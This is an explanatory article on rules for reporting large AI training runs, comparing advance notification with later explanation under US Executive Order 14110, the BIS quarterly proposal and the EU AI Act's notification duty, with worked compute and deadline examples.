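# Advance notice of large AI training runs and after-the-fact explanation of compute use

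## What is the difference between announcing a training run and explaining it afterwards?

Companies build the largest AI models by running thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. Governments and research groups have written or proposed rules for reporting this computing. Some require the developer, or the state where it operates, to declare the work before it begins, while others require an account only afterwards. The two best-known examples, the reporting under US Executive Order 14110 and the notification duty in the EU AI Act, mix the two approaches. Lawmakers chose to regulate computing power (compute) because it is hard to hide and easy to count. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, gives the usual reasons: training needs physical facilities that use a great deal of electricity, governments can restrict access to advanced chips, and engineers can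 count the calculations.

Suppose that an inspecting body (the regulator or treaty organisation that receives and checks declarations) visits a data centre with 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips and finds that they ran at full load throughout the previous month. At the chip's rated speed of 989 trillion operations a second, those 7.2 million chip-hours come to about 2.6 × 10^25 operations. Busy chips fall well short of their rated speed, but even at half that speed the total is 1.3 × 10^25, enough to train a model above the EU AI Act's threshold of 10^25 operations.

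If developers must give advance notice, the inspectors already have a document, written before the month began, in which the developer said what the computing would be for. They compare the machines' records with that document. If developers must instead explain their computing afterwards, the inspectors have no such document and have to ask, and whoever answers will already know what the inspectors have found.

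Inspectors can learn some things without asking anyone. Data-centre operators keep billing and maintenance records of chip-hours, chip types, network traffic and power draw, and Ansari rates these as usable for monitoring today. An inspector cannot tell from power draw alone whether the chips were training a model or simulating the climate. Software that also analyses network and memory traffic has identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs, though only where nobody was trying to fool it. None of this shows what a model is for. Often the operator cannot say either, because it rents out the chips and only the customer knows.

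### The terms

A training run is one continuous or planned process in which an AI model learns from data on a set of chips. Drafters have to decide which processes the term covers. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty to halt work towards AI far beyond human ability. It defines a training run as any process that optimises a model's parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. This includes pre-training, in which a model first learns general patterns from a very large body of data, as well as later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Under this definition, one model goes through several training runs, each with its own start.

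Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used in training, written as a power of ten, and a compute threshold is the amount above which a duty applies. A threshold is a poor measure of danger. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) describes training compute as a "very imperfect proxy" for a model's risk, worth using because it is relatively easy to measure, and advises against feeding it directly into high-stakes decisions. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) gives it the more limited role of an initial filter. The compute used in the unexplained month exceeded the threshold, which is a reason to ask about it but not proof of harm.

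A cluster is a group of networked AI chips that can work on one training run. The threshold for a "large" cluster depends on what the drafter wants to catch. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) calls a cluster large only if it has the computing power of thousands of high-end chips, even if they are spread across many places. Scher and colleagues would require monitoring of any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s. At their rated speed, 16 H100s would need about two years to reach 10^24 operations, the level above which the draft treaty bans training. A cluster small enough to escape monitoring would therefore be too slow to be of much use to someone cheating with that cluster alone.

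An anomaly is recorded compute use that does not fit what was declared or permitted. Inspectors therefore can't identify a month at full load as an anomaly without a declaration or limit to compare it with. Advance notices give them a separate baseline for every run. If developers file nothing beforehand, the only baseline is the general limit in the rule, and a run of 10^25 operations for a permitted purpose looks just like one for a forbidden purpose.

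### Five dates

A duty can attach to the decision to train, the start of the run, the moment the compute used crosses the threshold, completion, or the first use or release of the model. Months can separate these dates. The AI company Anthropic had planned to begin pre-training its next model in November 2026. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reported on 30 November that the company had put off the start until at least January to work on safety and security. The decision to train therefore came well before the start. Anthropic also said that, after training any model that "advances the frontier", it would wait 14 days before using it in research to make later models more capable. That wait would separate completion from first use in that research, and release to customers is a further step.

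Even the start of a training run can be unclear. Anthropic continued small-scale research and development during the delay, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). Some of that work might well count as training under the definition Scher and colleagues use, so a rule based on when training starts has to specify what counts as the start.

The date on which a run's cumulative compute crosses the threshold is the hardest of the five for an outsider to see, because no new machines arrive and the power draw does not change. Ansari points out that the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom have all relied on compute figures that developers report themselves, and that none of the three has an independent technical means of checking them. The developer can usually predict the crossing, because it knows how many chips it has booked and for how long.

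News reports of "advance review" often concern review before a model's release rather than notice before its training. Hess (2026), in *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models*, described in July a voluntary US scheme, then near completion, for evaluating advanced models before companies release them. A developer could cooperate fully with such a scheme without ever telling anyone that a training run was coming. By the time of the review, the developer has already used the compute, the trained model is on its servers, where a thief could copy it, and staff may have been using the model for weeks. A model that the company keeps for internal use need never be reviewed.

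Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), notes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that his company has long supported mandatory risk assessments when models are released commercially. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, he now also wants an assessment each time a company begins to train a new frontier model or to use one internally. Whoever drafts such a rule must decide separately whether the developer also has to send the result to a regulator before training starts. The assessment would serve as advance notification only if the rule required this.

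### Four duties, and what breaks them

Advance notification obliges a developer to report a planned training run before it starts. The rule does not by itself require permission, so the developer may go ahead once it has filed. The notice may include a purpose statement, which says what the compute is for. A developer breaks the rule by starting without a notice or by filing a false one. A missing notice is simple to prove because the inspecting body needs only the date training began, an estimate of the run's size and its own register of notices. It need not show what the model was for. But if the operator of the 10,000 chips replies that the chips were running molecular simulations that month, which would not have required a notice, the inspectors must again work out what the machines did.

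Under prior approval, a training run may not start until an authority consents. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues requires this for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations. Each state must hand over the training code, the data and an estimate of the compute before the run begins, and on-site inspectors from the United States and China must both agree in writing. A developer who files everything on time but starts without the signatures is in breach, although the same conduct would satisfy an advance notification rule. Because the treaty requires written consent, silence from the authority counts as a refusal.

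People often confuse prior approval with the power to stop a run. Diario TI reports that under Amodei's proposals, regulators could block training that poses an unacceptable risk. A regulator can hold that power without requiring every developer to wait for consent, and can combine it with any of the four duties. The power is of little use if the regulator learns about a run only after it has ended.

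Under routine reporting, a developer accounts for its past use every quarter or year, whether or not anyone suspects anything, and breaks the rule by missing the deadline or leaving something out. If it has nothing to report, staying silent is a breach only if the rule requires a report anyway. The US Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a strict version of that requirement in the Federal Register (2024) to carry out Executive Order 14110, which a later order revoked in January 2025. A company that had filed once and then fell outside the rule would still have had to file seven quarterly reports affirming that nothing had changed. Missing one would have been a violation even if the company's chips were idle. A company that never came within the rule could lawfully have filed nothing. The same quarterly form was also to cover activities planned for the following six months, so the proposal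 combined routine reporting with a kind of advance notice.

Under a rule that requires explanation only on request, a developer may run its chips for a month without reporting anything, provided the inspecting body has not asked. It breaches the rule if it misses the deadline for answering a question, or if its answer is false or evasive. The rule also needs a duty to keep records, because a developer that has lawfully deleted its logs can truthfully say that it no longer knows what the chips were doing.

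*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes how an operator's account of its compute use might be checked. The data centre keeps a register of what its chips did, a verifier re-runs part of the declared work to check it, and the operator then shows that the remaining chip-hours are too few for a violation. Suppose the operator in the example can document 6 million of its 7.2 million chip-hours. The remaining 1.2 million, at half the rated speed, amount to about 2 × 10^24 operations. That is below the EU's threshold but twice what the draft treaty would allow, so the operator would be cleared under the EU rule but still under suspicion under the treaty. Re-running the work also requires a computing facility that both sides trust, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order".

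A drafter can also decide that explanations given after a run do not count. Scher and colleagues would require a state that discovers an undeclared run above the thresholds to report and halt it. They would also presume that any unauthorised development that violates their training limits aims at superintelligence, and an innocent explanation given afterwards would not cure the breach.

### What each side claims

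Supporters of early notice say that it gives an authority time to ask questions, demand better security or, where the law allows, stop the run before most of the compute has been used. They add that a developer who has stated a run's purpose in advance cannot easily claim a more convenient one later. Supporters of later explanation say that it takes less work, because only developers asked by the inspecting body have to prepare an explanation. They also say that it is based on facts rather than plans, since a finished run has a known length, a known total of operations and a model that inspectors can test.

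The point about plans has some force. If Anthropic had filed a notice in October 2026 announcing a November start, the notice would have been wrong by at least six weeks, even if everyone had acted in good faith. Scher and colleagues allow for such changes even in their very strict draft treaty. Its technical body would approve a set of small modifications in advance, and developers would report each one as they made it. That keeps the notice accurate, but it requires more paperwork and inspectors who follow the run while it is going on. An explanation written after the run would have the right dates, but the model would already exist.

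## What did the United States ask companies to report under Executive Order 14110?

President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. In section 4.2, he gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to start requiring reports from companies "developing or demonstrating an intent to develop" powerful AI models, and from anyone who acquired, built or possessed a very large computing cluster (Federal Register, 2023). Companies had to report their plans as well as finished work, but they could begin training without waiting for a reply.

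The order calls such a model a "dual-use foundation model". It is trained on broad data, has at least tens of billions of parameters, and works across many kinds of task. It also performs well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, such as designing biological weapons or finding and exploiting software flaws. A company can't be sure before training whether a model will meet that last condition, so in practice the compute thresholds determined who had to report.

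### What section 4.2 covered

Developers had to tell the government about "any ongoing or planned activities" related to training, developing or producing these models, including how they secured the training process against sophisticated attackers. They had to report who owned and held the model weights (the parameters that training produces) and how the holders protected them. They also had to report the results of red-team tests, in which testers attack a model to find its flaws and dangerous abilities. Until NIST, the government's standards institute, wrote guidance on such tests, developers had to include the results of any they had run on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, attempts to influence real or virtual events, and self-replication.

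The order required owners of large computing clusters to report each cluster's existence, location and computing power, but not what they used it for.

The same duty would have produced some information before a training run and some afterward. A company knows its plans and security arrangements before the run begins, but the weights take shape during it, and testers can examine the finished model only later. The White House's fact sheet on the order, *Biden AI Exec Order* (2023), said that companies "must notify the federal government when training the model", but the order itself did not specify that timing. It required information "on an ongoing basis" and left the Commerce Department to decide when companies had to report their plans.

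He also set interim thresholds to apply until the department defined its own. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) proposed replacements in the Federal Register in September 2024.

| | Order, interim thresholds (2023) | BIS proposal (2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | A model trained with more than 10^26 operations | A training run of more than 10^26 operations |
| Mainly biological sequence data | More than 10^23 operations | Left to a separate survey |
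| Cluster speed | 10^20 operations a second | More than 10^20 operations a second |
| Network linking the machines | Over 100 gigabits a second | Over 300 gigabits a second |
| Location of the machines | A single data centre | No such condition |

A cluster of 10^20 operations a second needs about 100,000 H100s at their rated speed, ten times as many as the data centre in the earlier example of the unexplained month. At half its rated speed, such a cluster would reach 10^26 operations in about 23 days. The data centre in the example, with 10,000 chips, would need almost eight months at half speed, so its operator could train a reportable model on a cluster that it did not have to report. Its single month at full load would have stayed below the general US threshold.

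The interim threshold covered any model "that was trained using" more than 10^26 operations. Taken literally, this excludes models that a company has only planned, although section 4.2 also covered plans. BIS fixed this by applying the reporting duty to anyone who conducts a large training run or plans to conduct one within six months.

The repair created a different gap. BIS defined a training run as any process by which a model learns from data, but did not say whether companies should add successive runs together. Suppose a company uses 8 × 10^25 operations for pre-training and another 4 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning. The total, 1.2 × 10^26, exceeds the order's threshold, but neither run does so alone. In its comments on the proposal, the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade body, complained that the definition was unclear and asked BIS to list the activities that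 companies need not report (CCIA, 2024).

Only the lower threshold for biological data depended on what a model was learning, and even then developers had to consider the type of data rather than their intended use.

### The Defense Production Act

Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over industry for national defence. The section codified in the U.S. Code as *Investigations; records; reports; subpoenas; right to counsel* lets the president obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise", inspect premises, take sworn testimony and require people to keep records. An earlier executive order delegated this authority to the Commerce Department, which passed it on to BIS.

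Anyone who wilfully fails to comply faces a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both, according to PocketLaw's copy of the section. The law firm Arnold & Porter warned in *Advanced AI Models and Computing Clusters* (2024) that BIS could also compel a company that missed a quarterly notice to produce the information. A $10,000 fine would hardly matter to a company that can afford 100,000 chips, so the threat of prison for an individual would have been the stronger deterrent. A company that honestly failed to foresee a run would not have committed a crime, because the offence requires wilfulness.

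The choice of statute also influenced what BIS wanted to know, so its questions differed from those an authority enforcing a limit on training would have started with. To use the act, the bureau had to explain why each kind of information mattered to the defence industry. It said the government needed to know how many US companies were developing these models or had the hardware to do so, whether the models were reliable enough for military equipment, and whether attackers could disable or manipulate them. Another reason it gave was that officials might decide to "stimulate development" of such models.

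Critics thought the connection to defence too thin. At a hearing of the U.S. House of Representatives, a member objected that Biden was using emergency powers to make developers notify the government if they were "even considering" new AI systems, and asked what this had to do with defence production. The objection overstates the duty, which applied to companies that demonstrated an intent to develop a model above a very high threshold. The question about defence production is harder to dismiss. Representative Jay Obernolte put it to the Commerce Secretary, Gina Raimondo, in June 2024. *Rep. Obernolte Questions Secretary Raimondo on Abuse of the DPA* (2024), a critical account from the Americans for Prosperity Foundation, reports that she answered by pointing to other uses of the Defense Production Act, such as semiconductors. The Center for AI Policy, in its *Comment on BIS Reporting Requirements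 for the Development of Advanced AI Models* (2024), supported the reporting but urged Congress to authorise it explicitly, which would have settled the legal question.

### The survey of January 2024

On 26 January 2024, two days before the 90-day deadline, BIS sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning to develop potential dual-use foundation models. Raimondo described the survey as a way to make companies tell the government every time they trained a new large language model. Her description appeared in a Wired report that the Stanford Emerging Technology Review reproduced as *OpenAI and Other Tech Giants Will Have to Warn the US Government*.

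The bureau's existing regulations did not require automatic reporting. As the law firm Winston & Strawn explained in *Commerce Prepares for an AI Warfare Future* (2024), BIS had to issue a survey before anyone was required to respond. Under those regulations, a developer that the bureau had overlooked therefore had no duty to report. The survey did ask about the future, but a developer that answered in February and then planned a new run in June had no standing duty to report that run.

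Little is public about the answers, partly because the act restricts disclosure. The law firm Wilson Sonsini wrote in *Commerce Proposes New Reporting Requirement for Advanced AI Developers* that the U.S. Department of Commerce had collected initial responses from major AI developers and compute providers. In October 2024, the White House reported in *Key AI Accomplishments* (2024) that companies had notified the department of their red-team results, their plans to train powerful models and their large clusters. The department made the same claim in its statement on the order's first year. Neither statement gives the companies' names, the number of planned runs or how far ahead the notices came, so outsiders cannot check whether the plans proved accurate.

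The comments that companies' representatives later sent to BIS give some clues about the survey's questions. The Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA, 2024) wrote that the survey collected scores on a set of benchmarks, which are standard tests of a model's general ability. SIIA also asked the bureau to place less weight on a "pause" in development and to recognise that outside evaluators rarely decide whether a model is fit for release. Those requests suggest that BIS had asked about both subjects. The bureau called the exercise a "pilot survey" in a September 2024 press release, *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2024).

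The department proposed a separate rule on foreign customers on 29 January 2024, according to the National Law Review. It would have required US cloud companies, rather than developers, to alert the government when a foreign client rented computing to train a large AI model that could help with malicious cyber activity. Under the order, the reports would include the customer's identity and the existence of the training run. This part of the order rested on a declared national emergency over cyberattacks, as Biden told Congress in *House Document 118-75*, and not on the Defense Production Act.

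### The proposed quarterly rule

BIS published its proposal on 11 September 2024. It would have turned occasional surveys into a standing duty for companies to report on their own initiative. The duty would have applied to US citizens, permanent residents and companies, including companies' foreign branches, and to anyone located in the United States.

Each quarter, a company with a large run or cluster to report would have emailed BIS a notice, due on 15 April, 15 July, 15 October or 15 January. The notice would have listed the activities the company planned for the next six months, so one due on 15 April would have covered plans until 15 October. Successive notices would have overlapped by three months. A run planned well ahead for September would have appeared in the April notice and again in July, when the company could have corrected the details.

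The email could be brief. BIS would reply with detailed questions, and the company would have 30 calendar days to answer them. If BIS found the notice or the answers incomplete, the company would have 14 days to resubmit, and BIS could require further resubmissions until it was satisfied. If BIS only wanted an answer clarified, the company would have seven days and could ask for more time.

BIS set no deadline for itself. Suppose a company announced on 15 April that it would start a run on 1 May, and BIS took a week over each of its own steps. BIS would send its questions on 22 April, and the answers would be due on 22 May. If BIS found them incomplete on 29 May, the company would have until 12 June to complete them. If BIS asked for clarification on 19 June, the company would have until 26 June to reply. If the company trained on 100,000 H100s at half their rated speed, the run would have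 passed 10^26 operations around 24 May. The company would have obeyed the rule throughout, but BIS would have received only a date and a plan before the run, and most of the details only while it was under way.

After its last reportable activity, a company would have had to file seven quarterly affirmations with BIS, over 21 months. The operative text, the part that would have become law, required the company to affirm that it had no reportable activities. The preamble, the explanation before it, instead described affirming that nothing in the last report had changed. A company that still owned a cluster it had already reported could easily have been unsure which applied. The operative text covered "coming into possession" of a cluster, which happens once, while the order covered anyone who possessed one. CCIA and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, in *Establishment of Reporting Requirements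 for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), both asked BIS whether companies had to keep reporting the same cluster.

The preamble and the operative text also differed on past activities. BIS wrote in the preamble that companies would report activities "that occurred during that quarter" as well as those planned for the next six months, but the operative text required them to identify only planned activities. Suppose a company files nothing in April because it has no plans, decides in May to train a large model, and finishes on 10 July. Under the preamble, it must report the run on 15 July. Under the operative text, it could argue that the July email covers only future activities and that it has none. BIS could reply that the duty to notify falls on anyone who "engages in" a large run, whether or not it planned the run in time for an earlier notice. That is probably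 the better reading, but BIS would have had to win this argument in the very cases where a developer had given no advance notice.

### No field for purpose

The proposal listed four topics that BIS's questions had to address. Three came from the order: training activities and their security, the model weights, and red-team results. The fourth covered other information about safety and reliability, or activities and risks "that present concerns to U.S. national security". BIS could also ask about topics not on the list, so it could have asked what a particular training run was for. It did not have to ask, and a company did not have to volunteer a purpose in its quarterly email.

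BIS's proposed rule left some of the order's detail out of its operative text. It repeated Biden's list of red-team hazards only in the preamble, as METR, a research nonprofit that tests AI models, pointed out in its *Response to proposed rule by the Bureau of Industry and Security* (2024). METR asked the bureau to put the list back. It also noted that BIS asked about measures to "improve performance" on red-team tests, though a higher score is worse on a test of how well a model helps someone make a biological weapon.

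The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in Berkeley cited here as MIRI (2024), came closest to asking for a statement of purpose. It recommended a fifth topic on clusters, under which each provider would report the main use of its machines, including the shares that went to training AI models, running finished ones, and work unrelated to AI. MIRI acknowledged that providers would have to find out what their customers were doing. It also wanted developers to report whether they were fine-tuning models for particular fields, such as coding, cybersecurity or biology.

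Without such questions, the filings would have been of limited help in a dispute over how a reportable cluster was used during an unexplained month. Officials would probably have known that the cluster existed, who owned it and whether anyone had announced a large run, but not what the owner had meant to use it for. BIS could have demanded records or inspected the site under the Defense Production Act, but its proposal included neither check. In *BIS Rule for Establishment of Reporting Requirements*, the Future of Life Institute suggested a registry of large collections of chips, with increasingly strict verification, so that officials could compare companies' notices with a second source.

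### Objections to frequency and burden

BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded its thresholds, all of them "well-resourced technology companies", and that the survey would take them a total of 5,000 hours a year. The low end of that range was realistic for models, because BIS noted that the threshold for training compute exceeded "all or virtually all models in use" at the time. Early notices about models would therefore have concerned planned runs far more often than finished ones.

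Three trade associations criticized the estimate. Divided among 15 companies, 5,000 hours come to about 333 hours each, or 83 hours a quarter. CCIA wrote that this "vastly underestimates" the work, and SIIA agreed that quarterly reports would take considerably longer. The Chamber of Commerce said a company would have to consult infrastructure managers, model developers, red-team testers, the staff who forecast customers' demand for computing, and lawyers. It also described 333 hours as the most that BIS expected any company to spend. That is backwards, because the same total divided among five companies would be 1,000 hours each. None of the associations offered an alternative figure.

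The Center for AI Policy replied that compliance would cost little compared with developing large models or running clusters. Rough arithmetic supports this. A run of 10^26 operations takes about 56 million H100 chip-hours at half the rated speed, which would cost more than $110 million at an assumed price of two dollars per chip-hour. Even if the bureau's estimate were ten times too low and every hour of staff time cost $200, each of 15 companies would spend less than $700,000 a year on reports. Such thresholds also weaken SIIA's argument about start-ups, since a company that can pay for 10^26 operations is not small in any ordinary sense. The Chamber's point about specialists is stronger. Few people understand a training run, companies can't quickly hire more of them even with ample money, and a 30-day deadline could fall at the busiest moment of the run.

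The associations asked for fewer reports. The Chamber wanted one a year, while SIIA and CCIA would have accepted one or two. CCIA argued that quarterly filings would burden BIS as well, because officials would have to review large amounts of material quickly. It also wanted 60 days to answer questions, which would have moved the first answers in the example above from 22 May to 21 June.

If companies had filed only once a year, in January, and still described only the next six months, BIS would not have learned of a run that started in September until the following January, possibly after it had ended. To preserve advance notice, BIS would have had to ask for plans covering a full year, and MIRI observed that developers already struggle to predict six months of activity. MIRI considered the quarterly schedule broadly right and proposed that BIS tie the interval to the typical length of large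 training runs. It also asked for extra reports between the quarterly dates to catch sudden decisions and rapid advances, as did IAPS, a policy institute, in its *Response to BIS RFC on Establishment of Reporting Requirements*.

CCIA's proposal for unchanged clusters would have been easier for BIS to adopt. A company would describe a cluster once and then, if nothing had changed, affirm that it was still operating. BIS had already promised a similar "simple notification" in the preamble for companies with no updates, so the operative text needed only a clearer sentence.

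### Revocation

Comments closed on 11 October 2024. President Donald Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. He did so through Executive Order 14148, *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions*, as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* confirms. Some papers attribute the revocation to Executive Order 14179, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*, but Trump signed that order on 23 January, three days after the revocation. His later order *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), published in the Federal Register, gives the same signing date.

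The quarterly rule was still only a proposal. *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in AGORA's database of AI laws, described it as unfinished, based on a November 2024 copy. FR Tracker's page of the same title (2024) also lists it as a proposed rule. A tracker's label is weak evidence of whether BIS ever formally withdrew the text, but a proposed rule isn't binding either way. No company ever had to send the quarterly emails, and nobody learned how often developers' six-month plans would have matched the runs they carried out.

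When Trump revoked the order, he removed the instruction to collect the reports but left the statute behind it unchanged. The Defense Production Act lets presidents demand information while it is in effect and for two years afterwards. A later president could therefore try to use this power for AI again, but would face the same objection about defence production.

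## When must a developer notify the European Commission, and of what?

Since 2 August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers to notify the European Commission, the EU's executive body, of any general-purpose model whose training uses or will use more than 10^25 operations. The developer has at most two weeks to send the notice. Depending on what the developer knew and when, the deadline can fall months before training starts or some time after it has ended.

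### The presumption and the deadline

The Act places its duties on a model's "provider", meaning whoever develops the model, or has it developed, and puts it on the EU market under their own name. Providers of general-purpose models, which can competently perform a wide range of tasks, must keep technical documentation and publish a summary of the training data. If a model also poses "systemic risk", its provider must test it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from attackers.

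Under Article 51, a model counts as a systemic-risk model if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, or if the Commission decides it is equivalent to such a model. A model is presumed to have these capabilities once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 operations. The Commission can change this threshold itself, according to its FAQ on the Act.

The European Commission's *Article 52* requires the provider to notify "without delay", and at the latest two weeks after the requirement "is met or it becomes known that it will be met". Because of the word "or", a developer could claim that either event can start the two weeks, and wait until the run has passed 10^25 operations.

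Lawmakers expected developers to give notice sooner. In Recital 112, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces as *Recital 112*, they reason that training takes a lot of planning, including "the upfront allocation of compute resources", so providers can know before training is completed whether a model will meet the threshold. Recitals are introductory passages that help courts interpret the Act but create no duties of their own.

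The recital refers to knowledge before training is completed, not necessarily before it starts. Lawmakers wanted early notice so that the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, could anticipate which ones would soon reach the market and begin talking to their providers. They considered early notice especially important for open-source models, because a provider has less control once anyone can download the weights. Both aims concern release, so the AI Office could meet them with a notice that arrived halfway through a run.

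### When the two weeks begin

In July 2025, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) set an earlier date for notification. The Commission reasoned that developers plan and allocate their computing before the large pre-training run, so they should also estimate the model's total training compute before that run. If the estimate exceeds the threshold, they should notify the Commission within two weeks. If it does not, they should keep tracking actual and expected compute during training and for the rest of the model's life, and notify the Commission if the total has crossed the threshold or is going to.

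Suppose a developer rents the data centre from the earlier example, with its 10,000 H100s, for a training run lasting all of September. With the chips running at half their rated speed, it expects to use 1.3 × 10^25 operations. If it makes this estimate on 31 August, the notice is due by 14 September, when the run is almost half finished. If it makes the estimate on 15 June, while booking the chips, the notice is due by 29 June. The run passes 10^25 operations on 24 September. A developer that counted its two weeks from that date and notified on 8 October would be late under the Commission's interpretation.

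The date of the estimate matters a great deal, and the developer has some control over it. The guidelines require an estimate before the run but set no earlier date, so a company could leave the calculation until the last day and claim that it didn't know before then that the model would cross the threshold. However, the Commission wrote that a provider may have to notify if it "can reasonably foresee" that the model is reasonably likely to cross the threshold, and a June contract for 10,000 chips is good evidence of what the company could foresee in June. But Article 52 uses the word "known", and foreseeing that something is likely is not the same as knowing it. The guidelines also aren't binding. They describe how the Commission intends to enforce the Act, but only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively.

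Under Article 52, a developer can therefore start training before it notifies the Commission, and it does not have to wait for a reply after notifying.

A developer can also lawfully notify the Commission after training has ended. The simplest case is a short run. At half their rated speed, 100,000 H100s pass 10^25 operations in under three days, so a developer could finish training well within the two weeks it has to notify. It would still have to notify "without delay", and might struggle to explain why it held back a figure it already had.

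Honest mistakes can also delay notice. The Commission accepts estimates that are, in the provider's best judgement, accurate to within 30%. A developer that expects to use 8 × 10^24 operations has no notice to file, but a total 30% higher would be 1.04 × 10^25, which is above the threshold. If the developer discovered this only in the last days of the run, it could notify the Commission within two weeks of finding out and still comply, even if the model was already complete.

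The Act's transitional rules also produced late notices. The Commission expected providers to notify it by 16 August 2025 of any model that they had already trained, were training or were planning to train as of 2 August, if they meant to put it on the market later. Providers that had released their models before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply with the Act, which appears to allow them to notify two years or more after training.

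### What counts towards 10^25

Unlike BIS, the Commission made clear that companies should add successive training runs together. It counts the large pre-training run and all the provider's later development of the result as one model. Suppose a company uses 8 × 10^24 operations for pre-training and another 4 × 10^24 for reinforcement learning. The model's total is 1.2 × 10^25, so the company must notify. If the company planned both stages from the beginning, the Commission expects it to include both in its estimate before pre-training.

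Providers generally count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. This includes compute used to generate synthetic data (training material that another model has written), unless the data are publicly accessible. The provider must also count discarded samples, so if it generates 100 and trains on the best ten, it counts the compute for all 100. If it merges several models into one, it adds up the compute that went into each.

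The total excludes several large uses of compute. Providers need not count evaluations or red-team tests, which do not make the model more capable. They can also leave out experiments that only taught their staff something, such as a search for a more efficient training method. They also do not count the training of reward models, which score another model's answers during reinforcement learning, or the training of a "parent" model whose abilities they pass on to a smaller one through distillation.

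These exclusions make it harder to compare a notice with a data centre's records. If a quarter of the September computing in the example went on tests and abandoned experiments, the model's own total would be about 9.6 × 10^24, and the developer would not have had to notify the Commission. Inspectors who found heavy chip use but no entry in the register would first have to establish how much of the computing counted towards the model.

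A company that modifies someone else's model may also have to notify the Commission. The Commission suggests treating the company as a new provider if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. If the company cannot learn or estimate the original's training compute, and the original is a systemic-risk model, the threshold is a third of 10^25 operations, or about 3.3 × 10^24. The Commission noted in 2025 that few modifications were that large.

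### Models that never reach the market

Under Article 2, as reproduced by the law firm Osborne Clarke, the Act covers providers that put general-purpose models on the EU market, wherever the company is based. Its definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. Another part of Article 2 also excludes these models from the Act's scope, as IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* points out.

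Read literally, this could prevent early notice altogether, because every model is in development until its release. The Commission avoids that result by considering the developer's intent. Under its guidelines, a general-purpose model's life begins with the large pre-training run, and its transitional instructions covered models that companies were training "with a view to placing" them on the market. On this reading, a company that intends to sell its next model in the EU must notify the Commission before release, but a company training a model purely for research need not notify it at all.

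The Commission counts a model as placed on the market if it is used for internal processes that are essential for providing a product or service to others, or that affect people's rights in the EU. A bank's in-house model for deciding on loans would seem to qualify. It is less clear whether a model qualifies if a laboratory uses it only to help design later models. The laboratory could call this research, while the Commission could reply that the work is essential to the product the laboratory eventually sells. This matters especially for distillation, because a laboratory could train a very large model, keep it in-house and sell only a smaller model distilled from it that stays below the threshold.

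A company can also clearly exclude distribution and use of its model in the EU. If another business nevertheless builds the model into a product for the EU market, the Commission treats that business as the provider, and the original developer has nothing to report.

The guidelines set no special deadline for a developer that decides to sell a model in Europe only after training it. Suppose a laboratory trains a research model in November and makes that decision the following March. The most natural reading is that the two weeks begin with the decision in March, when the model has already existed for months.

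The developer's purpose therefore affects whether it must notify, but mainly through whether it intends the model for the EU market. The Commission also considers whether the model can perform a wide range of tasks. It does not class a model that can only forecast the weather or play chess as general-purpose, even if the developer used a great deal of computing. A developer could not escape the duty by describing a capable language model as a weather forecaster, because the classification depends on what the model can do.

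### What the notice must contain

Article 52 requires "the information necessary to demonstrate that the relevant requirement has been met". According to the guidelines, this should include, in particular, the estimated training compute to two significant figures, such as 2.3 × 10^25 operations, and how the provider calculated it, including any approximations. The Commission did not ask for the start date, the location of the chips or the purpose of the model.

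How much an inspector could do with the notice depends on the method of estimation. The Commission accepts two common ones. In the first, the provider multiplies the number of chips by the time they run, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieve:

C = N × L × H × U

The estimate for the September run used this method, and an inspecting body could compare each of its four figures with the data centre's records.

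In the second method, the provider works from the design of the model. For many large language models, training compute is roughly six times the number of parameters (P) multiplied by the number of tokens, or small pieces of text, in the training data (D):

C ≈ 6 × P × D

Training a model with 200 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens would take about 1.2 × 10^25 operations. A provider could report this calculation without mentioning the chips. Inspectors would learn more about the model but have less information to compare with the hardware.

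A provider can also argue in its notice that a model above the threshold should not count as a systemic-risk model, but it has to supply the evidence. The Commission expects actual or forecast benchmark scores, and strongly advises including other details that bear on capability, such as the model's architecture, training methods and expected tools. The AI Office could learn more about a planned model from these voluntary arguments than from the compulsory part of the notice.

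A provider that barely exceeds 10^25 operations has a fair chance with such an argument, because the Commission considers how far the model's compute exceeds the threshold and how the model compares with the most advanced ones at the time of the notice. Promising good safeguards will not help, because in the Commission's view a model with safeguards still poses the risks that they are meant to reduce. The provider's extra duties continue while the Commission considers the argument and stop if the Commission accepts it, but the provider must notify again if the facts change substantially.

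### Where developers record the intended tasks

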